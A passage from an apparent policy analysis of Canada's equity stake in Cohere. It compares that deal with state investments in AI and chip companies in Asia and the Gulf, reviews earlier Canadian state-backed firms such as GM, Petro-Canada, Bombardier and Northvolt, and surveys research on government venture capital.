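Small stakes cannot fill a large funding gap. ASML, rather than Bpifrance, supplied most of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in 2025, and a foreign company thus became the French champion's largest outside shareholder. Canada's direct stake gives Cohere a large domestic investor alongside Schwarz, which an investment of BDC's usual size could not have done. Whether that is worth $1.6 billion depends on how likely a foreign shareholder is to want something that Canada does not, and on whether Ottawa's contract would let the government object.

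## State funds and AI companies in Asia and the Gulf

Several Asian and Gulf governments have far more state capital to invest than Ottawa. South Korea and Japan are using it to build champions at home, and China spreads it across many companies. Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought stakes in American AI labs that were already ahead, while Saudi Arabia set up its own AI company.

### South Korea's growth fund

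South Korea launched its National Growth Fund in late 2025 with a target of 150 trillion won (about C$160 billion) over five years for AI, batteries, biotechnology and other sectors. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026), which uses another English name for the fund, reports that AI-related companies had received more than 8 trillion won (roughly C$8 billion) in investment and other financing by November 2026. The government plans to provide over 10 trillion won (roughly C$10 billion) more in 2027.

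Only part of the fund buys shares in companies directly. Korea's Financial Services Commission set aside 15 trillion won for direct investment and 35 trillion for funds that invest jointly with the private sector (*High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years*, 2026). The rest of the fund includes loans and infrastructure.

The direct investments began in March 2026 with Rebellions, which designs AI chips. The fund invested 250 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won*. The company raised 640 billion won from the fund, other policy sources and private investors, who contributed 340 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *640 Billion Won in Combined Policy and Private Funding*.

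Upstage, which develops language models for businesses and government agencies, came next and is the closest Korean counterpart to Cohere. The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage* breaks the round down into 100 billion won from the growth fund, 30 billion from the state-owned Korea Development Bank and 430 billion from private investors. Public money is therefore 23% of the round, about the same as Ottawa's share of a full Series E. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the authorities had approved a 560-billion-won investment, which makes the state's part look much larger than it is.

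The fund has not published what percentage of Upstage it owns. The Korea Times puts the company's value at more than 1 trillion won, so the fund's 100 billion won should amount to a stake of less than 10%, and the two state investors' combined stake should be less than 13%. No veto rights or board seats have been publicly disclosed.

In May the regulator approved a direct investment of about 800 billion won in FuriosaAI, another chip designer, to fund the expensive start of mass production, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*. It is unclear whether that total includes private money, as it did at Upstage. FuriosaAI turned down a US$800 million takeover offer from Meta in 2025, before the fund existed. Solomon wants to keep companies of this kind in Canada, and Korea is helping FuriosaAI at the stage when Taalas chose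 to sell to AMD.

Korea also has the state absorb losses before private investors do. The original plan, the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), set aside 1 trillion won from the 2026 budget for this purpose. The April plan keeps this arrangement for high-risk and very long-term projects. If such a project had 20 billion won of public money and 80 billion of private money, taxpayers would bear all of a 15 billion won loss. If the loss were 30 billion, taxpayers would lose their entire 20 billion and private investors would lose 10 billion. This arrangement probably attracts investors who would otherwise stay away, which is the additionality that Ottawa has trouble showing, but it leaves the state with the worst of the risk.

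### Choosing model developers by elimination

Korea's science ministry started a contest among model developers before Korea bought shares in any of them. The contest began in June 2025 and aimed for models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The main prize was the use of scarce Nvidia chips.

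The ministry picked five teams and dropped two of them, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. It then added a startup, Motif Technologies, through an extra selection. In August it cut Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The three were to get about 1,000 advanced chips in the second half of the year, up from 768 in the first.

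Motif's elimination caused a dispute because its model had the best score on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Team | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

Cohere's best model, Command A+, scored 37 in May, before Artificial Analysis made its index harder in October. Unless the company also changed the scoring over the summer, the model that Korea dropped scored ten points higher than Command A+.

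Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points in the August evaluation, expert opinion for 35 and user tests for 25. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) describes Motif's formal objection, in which the company complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four points. The index was worth 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so a 16-point lead on it became four points in the total score. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert reviews and five apart in the user tests, so a team that did badly in both could easily lose a four-point lead.

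The ministry said in its defence that it wanted models people could use. That is a reasonable aim, and it resembles the case for Cohere, whose customers pay more for private installation and support than for raw ability. But the ministry did not publish each team's scores, so outsiders could not check how it had applied its rules. It was also judging Upstage less than four months after another part of the government had approved an investment in the company. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but cutting Upstage would have been awkward for the state as a shareholder.

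By October the government had become less confident in its elimination contest. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, said the contest had "created a stigma" for the losers, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Companies had also told the ministry that they would need to pool resources instead of dividing them to compete with the leading models.

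The ministry now plans to put 4.7 trillion won, or about $4.9 billion, into a separate "frontier" project, about three times what Canada has committed to Cohere. Of that, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion to training data. The state would take equity so that the public shares in the returns, and private investors would have to match its money. Even so, in an interview on the Korean news site iNews24, Ryu called it unrealistic to try to match the richest American companies and set the goal near China's best models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

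The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. It switched to an open call, and from grants to equity, to avoid accusations of favouring particular firms, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member, objected that a company with 16 trillion won of capital, 11 trillion of it private, could become an exclusive privilege for a few, and that the government might pressure businesses to contribute. If all investors paid the same price per share, the state would own about 31% of such a company.

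The contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, who doubts that continuing it is worthwhile because companies and public bodies would prefer a successful frontier model to the contest's winners. The ministry planned to open applications for the frontier project once parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose the recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

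Korea used the contest to compare the candidates publicly before spending most of the money. Canada had no such public comparison. Ottawa relied instead on the judgment of private investors, who have no reason to ask which company would serve the country best.

### Japan's veto over Rapidus

Japan's government has backed a single company, Rapidus, on a much larger scale than Canada has backed Cohere. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, set up Rapidus in 2022 to manufacture advanced chips. It plans to begin mass production in Hokkaido in 2027 and compete with TSMC and Samsung.

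In June 2026, Rapidus (2026) announced that it had raised another 150 billion yen (about $1.3 billion) from the government. This brought total investment in the company to 424.95 billion yen, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). The state contributed 250 billion yen, or 59% of the total.

The Japanese state's voting power in Rapidus is much smaller than its shareholding. When it first bought shares in February 2026, it held a little over a tenth of the votes, according to Japanese press reports, because most of its shares would carry votes only if Rapidus got into trouble. It also holds a golden share, which lets it veto important management decisions, as Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026) reports. The managers can therefore run the company day to day, while the state can stop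 a sale it dislikes and take over if the plan fails. Ottawa could have asked Cohere for the same combination, and may have done so in the secret contract.

Japan has so far moved only a little from subsidies to ownership, the shift Tech Times describes. The state had given Rapidus about 2.6 trillion yen by June, according to the Japanese broadcaster NHK, cited in TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Shares account for less than a tenth of that. If Rapidus succeeds, the public will have paid for most of its early research without getting equity in return.

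*Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that Japan's industry ministry plans to invest the money over the three years to fiscal 2029. Rapidus needs it because it wants to borrow about 2 trillion yen from banks, which want to see enough shareholders' money in the company to protect their loans. *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* (권, 2026) puts the state's total equity investment at 650 billion yen after the increase. If private investors added nothing further, Rapidus would then have about 2.4 yen of debt for every yen of equity. Lenders get paid before shareholders, so a failure could easily wipe out the state's shares. The state's first obvious chance to sell them is the stock market listing planned for 2031.

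### China's many funds and its one-percent shares

China's central government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($12 billion) in January 2025. In December 2025 it started a much broader venture fund with 100 billion yuan of central money, which it hopes will grow to a trillion with contributions from local governments and private investors. The venture fund's official terms direct most of its money to young companies and cap a single investment at 50 million yuan (about $10 million), while Ottawa has committed about 160 times that amount to Cohere.

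Cities and provinces have their own funds and compete for the same companies. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the Beijing developer of the GLM models, announced four such investments in 2025. Funds in Hangzhou and other investors together put in more than 1 billion yuan, a state company in Zhuhai put in 500 million, and Chengdu put in 300 million. Two state investors in Shanghai then pledged 1 billion. The total is about 2.8 billion yuan, or $560 million. Investors valued Zhipu at about 24 billion yuan before it went public. At that valuation, the total would buy a little over a tenth of the company, split among the four cities.

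Each city hoped for offices, computing centres and local customers as well as a profit. Solomon has the same aim on a larger scale, and both he and the cities face the risk that several governments will pay for the jobs of one company. If four cities do so, most of them will be disappointed. The central government seems to agree, because in January 2025 it told local governments to stop creating investment funds to lure companies. Under the same guidelines, officials should not be judged on whether a single investment makes or loses money. A Canadian minister would be unlikely to get the same leniency after losing $1.6 billion on Cohere.

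Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of about HK$51 billion. Investors who had bought at a valuation of 24 billion yuan had a paper gain of about 70% at the listing price. They could not sell immediately because Chinese company law bars shareholders from selling pre-listing shares until a year after the listing.

When the Chinese state wants control, it uses a different tool that costs very little, a kind of golden share that officials call "special management shares". The stake is typically 1% of the subsidiary that holds a company's Chinese licences. Weibo, a social media company, disclosed in its annual reports that a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan, or $2 million, for 1% of such a subsidiary in 2020. The investor got the right to appoint one of three directors and to veto some decisions about content and future financing. A similar investor owns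 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and developer of the Doubao chatbot, and fills one of its three board seats. ByteDance has confirmed the stake and says it has no bearing on its business outside China.

These shares cost so little because the seller depends on the state for its licences. Canada could not get the same terms from Cohere, which can refuse to sell and whose investors would leave if it couldn't. The shares do show that a state's control over a company is only loosely connected to the percentage it owns.

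### Buying into the American labs

Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore buy shares in leading AI companies, almost all of them American, instead of building a national champion.

GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement also named the Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek (Singapore's other large state investor) and MGX (a technology investor that the Abu Dhabi government set up in 2024). None has published its percentage stake. The whole round bought 7.9% of the company (US$30 billion at a US$380 billion valuation), so each probably bought a very small share.

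The purchase was still very profitable. Anthropic was worth US$380 billion after that round and nearly US$1.3 trillion after its first day on the Nasdaq in November. If later share issues diluted the February investors by a tenth, the value of their shares roughly tripled in nine months. Qatar and GIC had also invested in September 2025, at a valuation of US$183 billion, alongside the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Some of the Canadian pension money that Adam Chambers mentioned has therefore gone to one of Cohere's competitors.

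Singapore mainly gets financial returns from its investment in Anthropic. The government may spend up to half of the long-term returns it expects on its reserves, and this funds roughly a fifth of its budget. That is a more reliable "share in that success" than Canadians can expect from one company, because a bad result at Anthropic would have little effect on the total return from thousands of holdings.

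Abu Dhabi also wants data centres. MGX joined OpenAI's US$6.6 billion round in October 2024 and was a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build data centres in the United States. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. G42, a local company, is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The planned capacity is one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Buying shares could not have secured the site on its own, because the chips need American export licences. The US government approved a large batch for G42 only in November 2025, after the Emirates had promised to invest heavily in the United States. The computers will be in Abu Dhabi, but an American company will develop the models and the US government could refuse to license more chips.

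Qatar has invested in Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It relies on a separate company, Qai, for infrastructure at home. In December 2025, Qai agreed to a US$20 billion joint venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield.

People disagree about how much influence such investors have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended seeking Gulf money in a 2025 memo to staff that WIRED obtained. He wanted purely financial investments that carried no control, but conceded that an investor who might pay for the next round gains some soft power over the company. I find this plausible, and it also applies to Ottawa. Cohere will probably need more money, so it will listen to a government that can provide it, even one without a veto.

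### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025 as a company it owns to provide data centres, cloud services and Arabic language models. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs Humain. Aramco, the state oil company, agreed on terms for a minority stake that October. Aramco already owns a small stake in Cohere through its fund Prosperity7.

Because the Saudi state fully owns Humain, it can set the company's strategy, replace its managers and keep it in Riyadh. Ottawa may lack these powers over Cohere. But the Saudi state cannot provide chips or a leading model, so Humain has had to look for both abroad, and it needs the same American licences as G42. In February 2026 Humain announced that it had invested US$3 billion in xAI, about 1.3% of xAI's reported value of about US$230 billion. The two companies are also planning a 500-megawatt data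 centre in Saudi Arabia.

Almost immediately, SpaceX bought xAI, and the xAI shares held by Humain, Qatar and MGX became stakes in a company that mainly launches rockets and satellites. The investors may profit from the exchange, but they had set out to own part of an AI lab. Ottawa could end up in the same position if Cohere's larger investors wanted a merger.

### Canada compared with the others

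The table gives approximate amounts in Canadian dollars. Percentages marked "est." are calculated from public prices.

| Government and company | Amount | Percentage | Known control rights | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Cohere | Up to $1.6 billion | 4.5% (est.) | None published; five promises | Global champion, sovereign AI |
| United States: Intel | $12.4 billion | 9.9% | Warrants if Intel gives up its foundry | Chipmaking at home |
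| United States: SandboxAQ | $700 million | Not published | "Non-controlling" | New materials |
| France: Mistral | Not published | Not published | None known | Growth and returns |
| Spain: Multiverse Computing | $110 million | Not published | None known | Domestic AI company |
| Britain: Ineffable Intelligence | Not published | Not published | None known | Keep AI labs in Britain |
| South Korea: Upstage | $140 million | Under 13% (est.) | None known | Sovereign AI |
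| Japan: Rapidus | $2.2 billion in shares | 59% of capital, far fewer votes | Golden share | Chipmaking at home |
| Chinese cities: Zhipu | $560 million | About a tenth (est.) | None known | Local industry |
| China: Weibo subsidiary | $2 million | 1% | Board seat and veto | Control of content |
| Abu Dhabi: OpenAI | Not published | Not published | None known | Returns, data centres |
| Qatar: Anthropic | Not published | Not published | None known | Returns |
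| Singapore: Anthropic | Not published | Not published | None known | Returns |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | Not published | 100% at launch | Full | National AI industry |

Canada is typical in taking a small minority stake alongside private investors and disclosing little about the terms. Most of the governments in the table have not published what percentage they own. The US government had to disclose the terms of its Intel investment because Intel is a listed company, and Korea disclosed how much of Upstage's funding was public.

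It is less usual for a state to concentrate its money in one company, as Canada has. Besides the Cohere commitment, Ottawa has promised $500 million for the Canadian Tech Growth Fund and $1.75 billion for venture capital. Cohere accounts for about 42% of the total, or 76% without the venture capital, most of which private managers will invest. By comparison, Korea's 100 billion won for Upstage is 0.7% of the direct investment budget of Korea's growth fund. The Canada Strong Fund could eventually diversify Ottawa's holdings, and a planned sovereign wealth fund of 20 trillion won would do the same for Korea's, but neither fund has bought anything yet.

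Japan and the United States have each put more money into a single company than Canada has. Both were funding chip factories, which cost tens of billions of dollars and are hard to move, yet Japan still got a golden share and the United States got warrants. Cohere's main assets are its staff and models, which could leave Canada far more easily. If Ottawa has no similar rights, it has taken a larger risk than either country on keeping the company at home, which it says is its main concern.

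## How earlier state-backed companies fared

Canada's record gives mixed support to Champagne's claim, "We've done it before in strategic industry". Canadian governments have invested in oil, cars, aircraft, satellites and batteries, with results ranging from a total loss to a return of more than seven times the investment in an oil field. The two investments most like the one in Cohere, in a new airliner and a battery company, did badly.

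The table covers five cases. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation or for interest on the money governments borrowed.

| Company or project | Public money in | Money back | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Chrysler | $13.7 billion in loans, mostly exchanged for shares | About $11.5 billion | Both survived |
| Petro-Canada | About $5 billion | Over $5.7 billion | Became profitable, merged into Suncor in 2009 |
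| Hibernia oil field | $410 million for the federal stake | About $3.1 billion by 2025 | Still producing |
| Bombardier's C Series | US$1.3 billion from Quebec for its stake | No sale proceeds known | Sells well as the Airbus A220 |
| Northvolt | $270 million from Quebec, plus a $240 million land loan | Nothing on the $270 million | Bankrupt in 2025 |

### General Motors and Chrysler

In 2009 Canada and Ontario joined the American government in rescuing General Motors and Chrysler. Ottawa provided two-thirds of the Canadian money and Ontario one-third. They feared that the collapse of either company would bankrupt parts suppliers that other carmakers in Canada also depended on.

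About $9.8 billion of the loans to General Motors (GM) became shares. The stake was 11.7% of GM's common stock and US$403 million of preferred shares, according to the Government of Canada's *Divestiture of the Government's Remaining Shares in General Motors* (2015). The finance department had expected to lose the whole amount but then valued the shares at $3.2 billion, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Support to the Automotive Sector* (2014).

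The governments of Canada and Ontario sold 65 million GM common shares in 2010 and 2013 for about $2.3 billion, and GM bought back their preferred shares at the end of 2014. Ottawa sold its last 73.4 million shares in April 2015 for about $3.26 billion, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada's sale of GM stock made C$3.26 billion* (2015). Ontario had sold 36.7 million shares a few weeks earlier. At the price Ottawa got, those shares were worth about $1.6 billion. The $1.1 billion in the headline of Canadian Manufacturing's *Ontario government sells remaining interest in GM for $1.1B* is probably Ontario's gain over the value in its accounts.

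The GM shares brought in roughly $7.7 billion in total, more than twice the early estimate but about $2 billion less than the loans they replaced. Because the governments had already recorded a large loss in 2009–10, they could report the later sales as gains. Ottawa sold its last shares two weeks before a federal budget that forecast a small surplus. A future finance minister could be tempted to time a sale of Cohere shares the same way.

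Chrysler received $2.9 billion. Its Canadian subsidiary repaid a $1.6 billion loan with interest, but the governments never recovered a $1.28 billion loan made to the American parent during its bankruptcy. The borrower was the "old" Chrysler, which the bankruptcy left as a shell, while the new company later made large profits (Radio Canada International, *Canada can't collect on billion dollar loan to Chrysler*, 2018). The governments received a stake of about 2% in the new Chrysler as compensation and sold that stake to Fiat for $132 million.

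The Canadian Press reported a $2.6 billion federal write-off for Chrysler. That figure overstates the cash lost, since an official quoted by Carscoops said it included accrued interest on a principal of US$1.125 billion.

The carmakers also made promises about production, and the Auditor General's staff found that the industry department had monitored those promises adequately. Chrysler's expired in 2011 and GM's in December 2016. When GM stopped assembling vehicles in Oshawa, Ontario, three years later, the governments had no shares left and no commitment to enforce. GM restarted assembly there in 2021. Cohere's promises on jobs and computing have a 2030 deadline, and Ottawa has not said what will keep the work in Canada after that.

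The government monitored the money much less closely. The industry department had no documents showing how GM used more than $528 million lent for general corporate purposes. Officials had also set aside $4 billion for GM Canada's pension plans, but released $1 billion of it to the American parent and had no record of how the parent used it. Nobody gave Parliament a full account of the rescue, and the auditors could not assemble one from public documents. The auditors still concluded that the aid had helped make the companies viable, according to a passage an MP read out at a committee hearing (openparliament.ca).

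A loss of about $2 billion may have been a reasonable price for avoiding a collapse. But it offers little evidence about the Cohere deal, because without support in 2009, factories that directly employed more than 20,000 people might have closed. Cohere had other investors and was growing.

The federal investment in Air Canada was a rescue too, and it made money. A CDEV subsidiary bought about $500 million of the airline's shares during the pandemic and sold them in 2024 for $544 million. The government made $43.8 million on the shares and another $82.2 million on warrants, according to CDEV's *Sale of Air Canada Shares*. Ottawa has not said whether it will get warrants from Cohere.

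### Petro-Canada and Hibernia

Parliament created Petro-Canada in 1975, when foreign companies dominated the Canadian oil industry. Petroleum News quotes a description of it as a way of "inserting a Canadian presence into the industry" without nationalising the industry. Ottawa wants a Canadian developer of AI models for a similar reason, but it owned all of Petro-Canada and had to build the company largely by buying others.

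Padova (2005), in *Federal Commercialization in Canada*, a study for the Library of Parliament, puts the proceeds from selling the company at over $5.7 billion, almost $750 million more than taxpayers had invested. That is a total gain of about 15%. If the average dollar stayed in the company for 15 years, the return was less than 1% a year, while Ottawa paid around 10% to borrow for much of the 1980s.

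Ottawa's proceeds from Petro-Canada depended as much on when it sold its shares as on how the company performed. In September 1995 it sold 118 million shares for a net $1.725 billion, or about $14.60 each, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petro-Canada emerging as a model of state oil company privatization*. It sold the last 49.4 million in 2004 for $3.2 billion, or $64.50 each (Government of Canada, 2004). At that price the shares sold in 1995 would have been worth $7.6 billion, but nobody in 1995 could have counted on the rise in oil prices that followed.

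Petro-Canada also improved as the state withdrew. According to Padova, the company was widely regarded as inefficient, oversized and debt-ridden before its first share sale in 1991. Within a few years, it had cut its workforce by more than 40%. This is an argument for leaving Cohere's management to private shareholders, which the government would probably do anyway with a 4.5% stake.

Hibernia, an oil field off Newfoundland, has been a much better investment. Ottawa took over 8.5% of the project in 1993 because Gulf Canada, one of the private partners, withdrew, according to CDEV's *2013-2017 Corporate Plan Summary*. The subsidiary that holds the stake had repaid all $410 million of its federal funding by the end of 2007, according to CDEV's *Annual Report 2007*. By the end of 2025, the subsidiary had paid $2.70 billion in dividends, according to CDEV's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

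The return is smaller if the federal cost includes about $1 billion in construction grants to the project. But Ottawa also has a contractual right to part of the other owners' profits, and CDEV has collected over $1.07 billion under these agreements since September 2019. Many CHIPS Act awards include similar profit-sharing agreements.

Hibernia is the clearest Canadian case of public money filling a gap left by a private investor. It also had the advantage of a physical asset that no one could move. Oil cost less than US$20 a barrel when Ottawa bought in and averaged US$69 in 2025. An AI model goes out of date quickly, so it doesn't hold its value as an oil reserve can.

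### Canadair and the C Series

CDEV has raised about $9 billion for the government by selling public holdings. Besides shares in GM and Air Canada, it has sold the satellite operator Telesat, the uranium miner Cameco and the aircraft makers Canadair and de Havilland. The total does not subtract what the government had put into the companies.

Ottawa bought Canadair in 1976 and financed its Challenger business jet. In 1982 Canadair lost about $1.4 billion, mostly because of the Challenger, and the government took over much of its debt. The government sold the company to Bombardier in 1986 for $140 million. Bombardier developed a regional airliner from the Challenger design, and Padova calls the sale particularly successful because the planes won a large share of their market. Canada kept an aircraft industry, but taxpayers had paid for the costly early years and Bombardier's shareholders received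 most of the later profits.

Bombardier later tried to build a larger airliner, the C Series, to compete with the smallest Boeing and Airbus jets. By 2015 it had spent more than US$5 billion and was running short of cash. Quebec agreed to pay US$1 billion for 49.5% of the partnership that ran the programme. Ottawa helped with repayable loans, including part of a $372.5 million package in 2017.

Public support then contributed to a trade dispute. Boeing complained to the American government that subsidies had let Bombardier sell the aircraft below cost, and the Commerce Department proposed duties of nearly 300%. An American trade commission later rejected Boeing's case, but Bombardier had already agreed in October 2017 to give Airbus 50.01% of the programme for a symbolic dollar. Airbus brought a worldwide sales force, greater buying power with suppliers and an American factory where it could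 assemble the planes. Quebec's share fell to about 16% when the deal closed.

Quebec's share rose to 25% in 2020, when Bombardier sold its remaining interest. The province invested another US$300 million in 2022, after writing off most or all of its first investment. Under the 2022 agreement, Airbus can buy out Quebec in 2030.

By other measures the C Series did well. Airbus renamed it the A220 and has delivered more than 400, many of them assembled in Mirabel, near Montreal. The programme also kept its head office in Quebec. Quebec's investment partly succeeded in preserving skilled jobs, and the province might have lost the factory without it. But the investment failed as an attempt to build a Canadian champion that could compete worldwide, because Airbus took over the programme.

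Bombardier is the most useful Canadian precedent for Cohere. It had a good product but competed against companies with far more money, and its need for a larger partner overrode the ownership plan that Quebec had paid for. Cohere could face the same choice if training competitive models becomes too expensive. The parallel is imperfect because Bombardier was an old listed company in financial trouble, and customs duties do not normally apply to software sold online.

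### Northvolt

Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker founded in 2016, looked like a strong choice when Quebec invested in 2023. Volkswagen, Goldman Sachs and BMW had already put money into it. European and Canadian politicians hoped it would reduce their countries' dependence on Chinese batteries. Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, helped announce a $7 billion Northvolt factory near Montreal.

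Quebec put $270 million into Northvolt's Swedish parent company through debt that could convert into shares, and lent another $240 million for the site of Northvolt's Canadian factory. Northvolt could not produce enough usable batteries at its first plant in northern Sweden. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and the parent company went bankrupt in March 2025. Quebec lost its $270 million and ended its support for the Canadian factory in September 2025. The land loan was better protected because Quebec could claim the property.

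The two governments had promised far more for the Canadian factory, including up to $4.6 billion in production subsidies. They owed none of these subsidies because the plant never made the batteries that would have triggered payment. Ottawa also appears not to have paid the construction money it promised. Quebec lost money mainly by financing the parent company before anyone knew whether the business would work.

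Northvolt shows the risk of relying on private investors to pick the winner, as Ottawa has done with Cohere. Experienced investors had examined Northvolt, and some, like BMW, were also its customers, but they still misjudged it. Cohere has a considerable advantage because it already sells a working product. However, as far as is publicly known, Ottawa is paying Cohere for shares rather than for results.

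### Why visible successes mislead

Petro-Canada's name is still on filling stations across the country, but far fewer Canadians remember NovAtel, a mobile phone maker that Alberta's government supported in the 1980s. Boardman and Vining's *A Review and Assessment of Privatization in Canada* (2012) lists the 1992 sale of NovAtel's two businesses for $38 million and $3 million. Alberta taxpayers had lost roughly $600 million on the company.

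A list of champions drawn from memory will include more successes like Petro-Canada than failures like NovAtel because of survivorship bias. If a government backs 20 companies and three succeed, someone who studies only those three will conclude that state support always works, when the success rate is 15%. Even that rate means little without comparing it to the rate for similar companies that got no support.

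Selection bias arises when the companies that get support differ from the others from the start. In a simple comparison:

observed difference = effect of the support + difference that would have existed anyway

Companies that are already growing quickly when a government invests in them will probably do better than average afterwards, even if the money changes nothing. Cohere's recurring revenue was growing by more than 165% a year when Ottawa committed its money, so continued growth alone would not show that the policy worked.

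The bias can also make state backing look worse than it is. A government that rescues failing carmakers will own companies that perform worse than healthy ones, even if the rescue saved thousands of jobs. Someone who compared GM with Toyota would blame the state for problems that began before the rescue.

Boardman and Vining found that investment, dividends and sales per employee tended to rise at Canadian companies after governments privatized them. This is some evidence that private owners ran the companies better, but the gains may have other causes. Governments chose which companies to sell and often restructured them first, and most of the sales took place between 1985 and 1995, before a long economic expansion.

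### Government and private venture capital

The research closest to the Cohere deal compares startups with different mixes of public and private investors. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) used data on about 28,800 companies in 126 countries that received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It counted a company as successful if the company listed on a stock exchange or was acquired.

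Companies with both government-backed and private investors did better than those with only private investors when a moderate share of their money came from government-backed funds, but worse when that share was large. To check whether this was only selection bias, the economists used instrumental variables. This method looks for something that affects a company's chance of getting public money but doesn't otherwise affect its success. The results suggested that hidden differences between the companies did not explain the pattern.

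Cohere would probably count as a company with moderate public funding. If it raises the full Series E, Ottawa will have supplied about 17% of all investment in the company (US$1.14 billion of US$6.6 billion), plus smaller sums from other federal bodies. If the round stops at about US$2.5 billion, Ottawa's share rises to 28%.

Two other findings are less encouraging for Ottawa. The better results applied only to funds that governments supported but did not own outright, and Ottawa owns CDEV outright. The worse results came largely from investments made when private venture capital was plentiful, as it was for Cohere in October 2026. This finding concerns companies with a large public share, so it may not apply to Cohere, but it fits the difference between Hibernia, which had lost a private partner, and Cohere, which was still attracting investors.

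Another problem with this comparison is that its measure of success includes acquisitions. Taalas counts as a success because AMD agreed to buy it, but Solomon considers the sale a loss to Canada. Evidence that public money makes good exits more likely therefore doesn't show that it keeps companies in the country.

In a later version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both public and private investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only public ones. Countries and periods with more government venture capital also had more venture-backed companies. This suggests that public funds mostly add to private investment. However, governments may also launch funds when they see a promising startup industry, which would produce some of the same pattern.

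In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) studied a nearly complete set of Canadian companies with venture capital. Companies with government-sponsored investors did worse than those with private investors on several measures, including value creation and innovation. Private funds might have chosen better companies, or government-sponsored funds might have driven out private money and given companies less useful help. The economists found evidence for the second explanation but called it only suggestive.

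Many of the Canadian funds in that study were "labour-sponsored", which meant they raised money from ordinary savers by offering them tax credits. They tended to invest small sums, and the tax break let their managers attract savers even when returns were poor. CDEV has neither feature. The study is more relevant to the design of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, whose managers will have to choose young companies and help them grow.

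### Industrial policy in China and South Korea

In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) studied support for whole industries. They measured how subsidies, tax holidays, cheap loans and tariffs affected productivity at medium and large Chinese industrial companies from 1998 to 2007. Support raised productivity growth more in industries where competition was already strong. The gains were also larger when governments spread support among many companies in an industry, or favoured younger and more productive ones.

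A simple index measures how widely a government spreads its money among companies. It equals one minus the sum of the squares of each company's share of the total. The index is 0 if one company gets everything and 0.9 if ten companies get equal amounts. If Ottawa paid Cohere $1.6 billion and the Canadian Tech Growth Fund gave 20 other AI companies $25 million each, the index would be about 0.42, because Cohere would have 76% of the money.

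This finding is a reason for Ottawa to be careful, but Chinese factories are a poor guide to language model developers. Twenty textile companies can compete within one country, but training a strong language model costs so much that splitting $1.6 billion among 20 developers might produce no useful model. Cohere also has many foreign competitors, which could give it the same incentive to improve. The finding is more relevant to Ottawa's purchasing, where sole-source contracts have shielded Cohere from rivals.

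The best-known success is South Korea's campaign to build heavy industry from 1973 to 1979, which Lane (2025) studied in *Manufacturing Revolutions*. The government directed cheap credit and other help to steel and other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It acted largely because it feared that the United States would withdraw its troops, and the campaign ended after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated.

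These events make the case useful for research because neither the start nor the end of the campaign depended only on how well the industries were doing. Lane compared the chosen industries with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the campaign. The chosen industries grew faster and became stronger exporters, and the gains lasted after support ended. Industries that bought their products, such as users of Korean steel, also benefited.

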